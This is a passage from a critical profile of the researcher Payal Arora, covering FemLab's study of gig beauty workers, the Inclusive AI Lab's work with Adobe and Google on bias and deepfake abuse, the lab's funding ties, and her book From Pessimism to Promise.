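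In *The Case for Femwork*, a short comment for the magazine *Computer*, Arora and Raman (2024) presented the idea to engineers. They argue that if designers build it into databases and digital systems, inclusion becomes the default.

Urban Company's ratings can illustrate these ideas, although Arora and Raman did not suggest the changes described here. Inclusive design might mean showing a worker why her score fell, and having a person check a low rating before the company sends her to retraining. A care-based network could let her see colleagues' warnings before she accepts a booking, so she would no longer have to pay a penalty to avoid a known abuser. Under collective governance, workers' representatives would help set the score at which the company blocks an account, and would hear appeals. With an empathetic vision, the company would ask whether the customer let her use the toilet, as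 well as whether she wiped the doorbell.

The women speak freely on WhatsApp partly because the company does not run the groups. A warning system inside the app would let managers see who was complaining, and customers would want a chance to answer accusations. A designer can use the four routes to decide whose needs to consider first, but they give little help when protecting workers means watching them more closely. Arora and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they ask whether including people in data systems may expose them to further exploitation.

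### Effects on platforms and policy

FemLab originally aimed to do much more than publish research. IDRC expected it to produce a model that garment workers could use on a large scale to take their complaints to the managers at the top of a supply chain. Varner, a Norwegian clothing company, agreed to cooperate and to introduce FemLab to other brands so that the team could study how to improve factory inspections. Linnea Thompson, a social responsibility specialist at Varner, had earlier written an article with Arora on crowdsourcing and digital unions that helped inspire FemLab. The team was also talking to two UN agencies, and its talks with one of them, the refugee agency UNHCR, preceded the study of digital leisure in Brazil.

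The documented results are more modest. Dowie credits FemLab with producing useful research on how women organise, making information about working conditions public and helping young researchers start their careers. She refers only to a "potential impact" on workers' representation in supply chains. She believes the project influenced a change in the public conversation that the pandemic had already begun. But she gives no example of a company or government that acted on its findings, though as the funder's representative she had good reason to mention one.

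Urban Company made changes under pressure from its workers. On 8 October 2021, more than 100 women protested outside its head office in Gurgaon, near Delhi. According to Scroll.in, the company first threatened to block their accounts and called for police action, then met some of their demands as workers and the media kept up the pressure. Komarraju notes that the company also decided to start a programme to improve customers' behaviour. The Gurgaon workers had organised through WhatsApp, which supports FemLab's view that informal groups can lead to collective action. FemLab had no documented part in the protest.

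In March 2025 the company launched Insta Maid, later renamed Insta Help, which offered domestic workers within 15 minutes of a booking. Unions asked whether the service amounted to modern slavery. In *Gig Platforms Will Intensify the Disposability of Domestic Workers* (2025), an interview with the Indian news site BehanBox, Komarraju warned that such platforms would make the women who do this work even easier to discard.

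## What does Arora do at Utrecht University?

Arora has held the chair in Inclusive AI Cultures in Utrecht's Department of Media and Culture Studies since January 2024. "Inclusive AI" is her term for AI whose data, design and governance draw on the people usually left out, chiefly in the Global South. When she was appointed, she explained her aims in Utrecht University's *When it comes to digital culture*. She said that technology companies tend to see poorer countries as copycats and aid agencies see them as beneficiaries, so neither learns much from them. She wanted to study young people in those countries as creators and innovators as well as users, and to advise governments and companies on AI that puts the most marginalised first.

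### The Inclusive AI Lab

Arora does much of this work through the Inclusive AI Lab, which began on 8 October 2024 as the Inclusive AI Group. She leads it with Laura Herman, head of AI research at Adobe, the American company that makes Photoshop and the image generator Firefly. Arora's 2026 CV lists her as the lab's founder, but in World Summit AI's 2025 interview *Reimagining AI for the Majority World*, she says she co-founded it with Adobe's head of AI research.

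According to Utrecht University's *Event Recap*, four researchers led the first projects. Marianna Capasso worked on AI ethics across cultures, Weijie Huang on gender, AI and gaming in China, and Lucie Chateau on making creative AI more diverse. Wakanyi Hoffman explored AI based on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are understood through their relations with others. The partners in Utrecht University's *Inclusive AI* include the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, the Institute of Technology & Society in Rio, General Electric, KPMG and the design firm IDEO.

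According to the university, the lab starts from the claim that the text and images used to train AI systems often come from "WEIRD" societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), and mainly from white, middle-class, heterosexual people. The university also says that the Global South has 90 per cent of the world's young people but is poorly represented in these training data. A system that learns from such data will tend to treat one part of the world as the norm.

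The university gives no measurements to support this, but Adobe found a related problem in its own product, Firefly. Adobe's *Building with everyone is just building better* reports that prompts such as "CEO" or "doctor" often produced pictures of a narrow range of people, while "drag queen in outer space" worked unreliably or not at all. Adobe's staff analysed more than 200,000 images and prompts to find the gaps. The company says better labels and training data have since made Firefly more accurate and inclusive.

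One of the lab's projects, the EU-funded FINDHR, is about software that finds and ranks job candidates. Such software can learn from an employer's past decisions and then repeat any discrimination in them. The Erasmus Centre for Data Analytics, where Arora worked before Utrecht, says the project generates "semi-synthetic" datasets for partners such as the recruitment company Randstad. Such datasets combine real records with artificial ones so that developers can, for example, balance the numbers of men and women among successful candidates. The centre dates the project from 2022 to 2025. Arora's CV gives 2020 as the start, which looks too early, because the Horizon Europe programme that funds the project began only in 2021.

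### Pictures of women at work

Adobe funded "Debiasing Data for Creative AI", which ran from 2024 to 2025. Arora also advised the company's product equity team. According to Utrecht University's *Diversifying the Creative Commons*, her task was to build picture collections on the theme "Women at Work" at three sites in India, covering rural, urban and disabled communities.

In *Open doesn't mean equal*, Gupta and Arora describe the work with disabled women. Siddhi Gupta, the lab's field lead in India, teaches at a design school in Bangalore. In 2024 she asked a class whether they had heard of Creative Commons, a set of licences that let people share work for others to reuse legally, and none of them had. During internships the students relied on AI and paid picture libraries, and one complained that her studio's library had few images of well-to-do Indians.

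The researchers worked with Enable India, an organisation for people with disabilities, and asked working women to photograph "a day in your life", including their colleagues and tools. They then discussed which pictures represented the women best. Kritika, 37, who uses a wheelchair and worked in a training department, wanted to look focused but cared more about looking happy. Riya, a 21-year-old design intern with a hearing impairment, preferred a picture of a two-way conversation to one of somebody talking at her.

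The researchers also asked the women to write prompts for AI image generators. The women rarely described themselves as visually or hearing impaired, and focused on their clothes, expressions and surroundings. Some no longer used aids and others had unpleasant memories of them, but all the women felt that pictures should include aids to make disabled women more visible at work.

These wishes are hard to reconcile. A generator given only a description of clothes and expression will probably draw a woman with no visible disability. A picture that shows its subject with an aid she no longer uses makes disability visible but is less true to her life, and the company had asked for "authenticity". Gupta and Arora accept that the two aims can conflict, and say that disabled people must decide how they appear.

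The method is a good way to learn how people want others to see them. It's unclear whether it reduces bias, because Gupta and Arora don't compare the pictures an AI system makes before and after adding the new images. They also don't say how many women took part.

### Creative data justice

Arora's article *Creative data justice: a decolonial and indigenous framework to assess creativity and AI* appeared in *Information, Communication & Society* in 2024. "Decolonial" here means questioning standards that Western countries spread through colonial rule and still treat as universal. The lab applies the idea by asking whom AI represents, who contributed the material, and who gets the credit, ownership and money.

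Copyright answers some of these questions, but it works best for recent works by known authors. A village's traditional textile pattern may be centuries old and have no single author, so a company could copy it into a training set without owing anyone anything. In *Geographies of Hope*, Huang, Arora and Zarzycka (2026) raise the related case of AI systems that remix indigenous symbols without consent or credit. They suggest cooperative licences, under which a community would decide together how others may use its culture.

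The framework fits awkwardly with the project in India. Many Creative Commons licences allow a company to use a picture for free, and some do not even require it to credit the photographer. More pictures of disabled women in the commons may improve how AI represents them, but the women might earn nothing from it. Adobe asked Arora for recommendations on fair use, so it at least recognised the problem.

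### Deepfakes and women's safety

Google funded "GEN(der) AI Safety in the Global South", a project on AI-generated sexual images of real people made without their consent. Huang and colleagues cite a count of 95,820 deepfake videos in 2023, 98 per cent of them pornographic. Women made up 99 per cent of the victims.

In *Deepfake Abuse and Gendered Digital Creative Violence*, Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka (2026) studied deepfake abuse in Mexico, which has an unusually strong law against it. The Ley Olimpia, named after the activist Olimpia Coral Melo, sets a prison sentence of three to six years for making or sharing intimate content without consent. But about 95 per cent of the 3,205 investigations that authorities in Mexico City opened between 2020 and 2024 never reached the judicial stage.

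Between February and September 2025, the researchers interviewed six survivors aged 19 to 34, two campaigners, two lawyers and two academics, and consulted a government official and a representative of UN Women. Survivors described having to protect themselves. Prosecutors told one woman to stop posting pictures of her body and show only her face. Another woman checked who had viewed her posts and blocked every profile she didn't recognise, about 200 in all. In one case, prosecutors lost a USB drive of sensitive evidence and asked for another copy. A campaigner said that abusers favour Instagram Stories, which disappear after 24 hours, often before the company has acted on a report.

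Arora and colleagues call this kind of abuse "gendered digital creative violence", meaning the use of generative technology to fabricate sexualised or degrading images that do serious harm. They chose the word "creative" because the harm begins when somebody makes the image, before anyone shares it. Platforms have mostly concentrated on sharing. They convert a known abusive image into a digital fingerprint and block later uploads that match. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, and the abuser can keep producing variations. The researchers therefore want companies to make such images harder to create, as well as to remove them afterwards.

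This technical argument does not depend on the interviews, which contain less about AI than the title suggests. Only two of the six survivors had suffered deepfake abuse, and the other four older forms of image-based abuse. One of the most disturbing cases, in which a student and his classmates shared memes about his girlfriend's murder before he killed her, dates from 2019, before today's image generators. The interviews are better evidence that police and families still blame victims than that AI has changed the experience of abuse.

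The evidence is also thin for the study's hopeful example, OlimpIA, a WhatsApp chatbot that offers survivors emotional support and legal guidance and refers them to human helpers. Arora and colleagues say it proves that the technology behind harassment can also provide care. But they don't measure how well the chatbot works, and the survivor they quote in its support seems to be describing a person, thanking "Olimpia, who shared my situation" and adding that "she kept me updated".

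The project criticises the habit of leaving safety to potential victims, but has not entirely avoided it. Data School's *Gen(der)AI Safety*, which announces a workshop by Arora and the anthropologist Kiran Vinod Bhatia, describes a planned session on campaigns to teach communities the digital skills to limit harm from deepfakes.

### Money from technology companies

Arora has worked as a consultant for companies that also paid for her research. Her consulting for Adobe from 2022 to 2025 included research into digital creativity in Brazil and India and advice on the company's creative AI tools. Utrecht University's *Next-Gen AI* records a consultancy for Google in 2024 and 2025 on privacy in the Global South, especially women's safety. The Google work overlaps in time and subject with the project on deepfakes.

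The Mexican study's three authors are fairly open about its funding. They disclose an "unrestricted academic award" from Google and identify one of themselves, Marta Zarzycka, as a research lead there. Researchers at Utrecht recruited the participants and did the main coding of the interviews independently, which limited Google's influence, though all three authors helped develop and edit the article. The only companies the article criticizes by name are Meta and Telegram. This may only reflect where the abuse took place, but Google also makes generative AI.

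Disclosure is weaker elsewhere. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the Google award and Zarzycka's role but declare no conflict of interest in an article about how governments should regulate AI. Gupta and Arora refer to Adobe only as "a design company".

Arora believes that academics must learn to find common ground with companies if they want to affect society. She told World Summit AI that the lab's members "can separate people from institutions" and work towards a shared goal. Working with Adobe's staff has a practical advantage because they, unlike outside critics, can change what goes into Firefly. But Arora's good relations with Herman don't prove that people can be separated from institutions, since Adobe as an institution provides the money and decides what to do with the results.

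In an *Open Letter* (2025), some academics in the Netherlands called on Dutch universities to reconsider any direct financial relationship with AI companies, and compared the technology industry to tobacco and oil. The letter is a general protest against the uncritical adoption of AI and is not aimed at Arora's lab, but its concern about independence applies there because the lab's co-leader works for Adobe.

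### *From Pessimism to Promise*

The lab launched alongside Arora's latest book, *From Pessimism to Promise*, which MIT Press had published that September. In it, she describes the West as preoccupied with the dangers of AI and the Global South as more hopeful, even though people there know the risks. At the launch she said that "pessimism is a privilege", arguing that people with wealth and stability are free to dwell on what might go wrong, while others see AI as a chance to get ahead or simply to survive.

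The book develops a theme of *The Next Billion Users*, that people who face strict families, censorship or surveillance may find more freedom online than anywhere else. A policy that restricts their access to reduce risk can harm them more than it protects them. Arora calls the ways young people use AI to build their futures "algorithms of aspiration", and wants Western designers to learn from them.

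She draws on ethnographic research and her work with public and private organisations. This material can show what people hope for and why, but it is weaker evidence about the mood of whole continents. Western critics are also not wrong just because they live comfortably. The women in Mexico who stopped posting pictures or wrapped a phone in foil had good reason for pessimism, and they were not speaking from privilege.

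At the launch, the media scholar Bruce Mutsvairo pointed to the political risks of AI in semi-authoritarian states such as Uganda, where governments can exert power by controlling digital tools. This is a serious problem for the book's thesis, because a young entrepreneur's optimism does not protect her from her government. It also suggests that some of the best reasons to worry about AI come from the Global South.

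Arora sees some basis for such worries. She told Khaleej Times that scepticism about AI comes from history, since every technological revolution promised progress and brought inequality with it. But she said people also once feared radio, television and even books, then absorbed them into ordinary life, so the task is to reshape AI rather than resist it. However, a technology can become familiar and still do harm. Customer ratings are now ordinary, and FemLab's research on beauty workers describes how they can harm the women who depend on them.

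Huang and colleagues build on the book's proposals in a framework for women's safety that they call ABCDE: alliances, beta-testing, collective rights, design justice and empowerment. Under beta-testing, the most distinctive idea, governments would develop AI policy through small trials and regular revision, as software companies do when they release unfinished products to a few users and fix them in response to complaints. In Pakistan, the Digital Rights Foundation's helpline has received more than 20,000 cases, which could show lawmakers where victims are not getting help.

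Alliances would let campaigners and affected communities help make the rules, alongside companies and governments. Design justice means asking what a system allows its most marginalised users to do and what it prevents them from doing. One example is an AI model that UN Women and a UN computing centre trained on Spanish-language data to flag sexist posts on X. As an example of empowerment, Huang and colleagues cite AymurAI, an Argentine tool that helps court staff remove personal details from rulings on gender-based violence so that campaigners can use the rulings.

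Collective rights would let a whole group object to the use of its data or seek redress for harm. This could help an indigenous community whose symbols a company has copied, but it could hurt women if their community's leaders want to control how women dress or appear. The Mexican study warns of a version of this danger, in which platforms that give in to very conservative demands could end up censoring pictures of women altogether. Huang and colleagues developed their framework from policy documents, campaign texts and media coverage, and have not tested it in practice.

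The book's tone differs from that of "AI isn't going to save us", an opinion piece Arora wrote in 2021 for Rest of World, a news site about technology outside the West. By 2025 she was complaining to World Summit AI about "doomsday divas" and calling AI a crucial tool that could "help sustain humanity". The two positions are compatible, since a tool can help people without saving them. She also continues to criticise "AI for Good" schemes, which in her view still assume that the rest of the world only receives what the West invents. But her main target has changed from excessive faith in AI to excessive fear of it.

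*From Pessimism to Promise* won a silver medal in the emerging trends and AI category of the 2025 Axiom Business Book Awards and was longlisted for the 2024 Porchlight Business Book Awards. Its endorsers include Don Norman, author of *The Design of Everyday Things*, and Charles Hayes, a former managing director of IDEO. Hayes is not a disinterested reader, because Arora has consulted for IDEO since 2022.

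### Advisory posts, honours and work in 2026

Arora sits on the advisory committee of the United Nations University's electronic government unit in Portugal. United Nations University confirms the post, and her CV gives the term as 2024 to 2030. The CV lists her on the advisory board of the ICRIER Prosus Centre for Internet and Digital Economy, an Indian research centre, from 2021 to 2030. Her shorter appointments include one to a group on digital public infrastructure at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, in 2025 and 2026.

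According to her Utrecht University staff page, in 2025 Arora won the Women in AI Benelux Award for her work on diversifying AI and appeared on the list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics.

Besides the two articles on deepfakes, Arora's work in 2026 included keynotes in May on inclusive AI at the Katapult Festival's investors' day and on "more than human design" at a business forum in Athens. In October she visited the University of Cape Town, where she met postgraduate students, gave a staff seminar and took part in a workshop with the university's centre for innovation in teaching. The university's account of the visit, published on allAfrica as *South Africa* (2026), describes her as a critic of pessimism who also acknowledges the harms of technology.

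Her next large event is a festival and summer school in Utrecht from 7 to 11 June 2027 for master's and doctoral students, researchers and practitioners. Utrecht Summer School's *Inclusive AI Lab Data CARE Festival & Summer School* argues that work on AI safety has become too focused on risk, and that defenders of copyright romanticise a system that has failed most of the world's creative workers. Participants will discuss fairer ways to credit and pay those workers, and how AI might help detect abuse without becoming a means of control.
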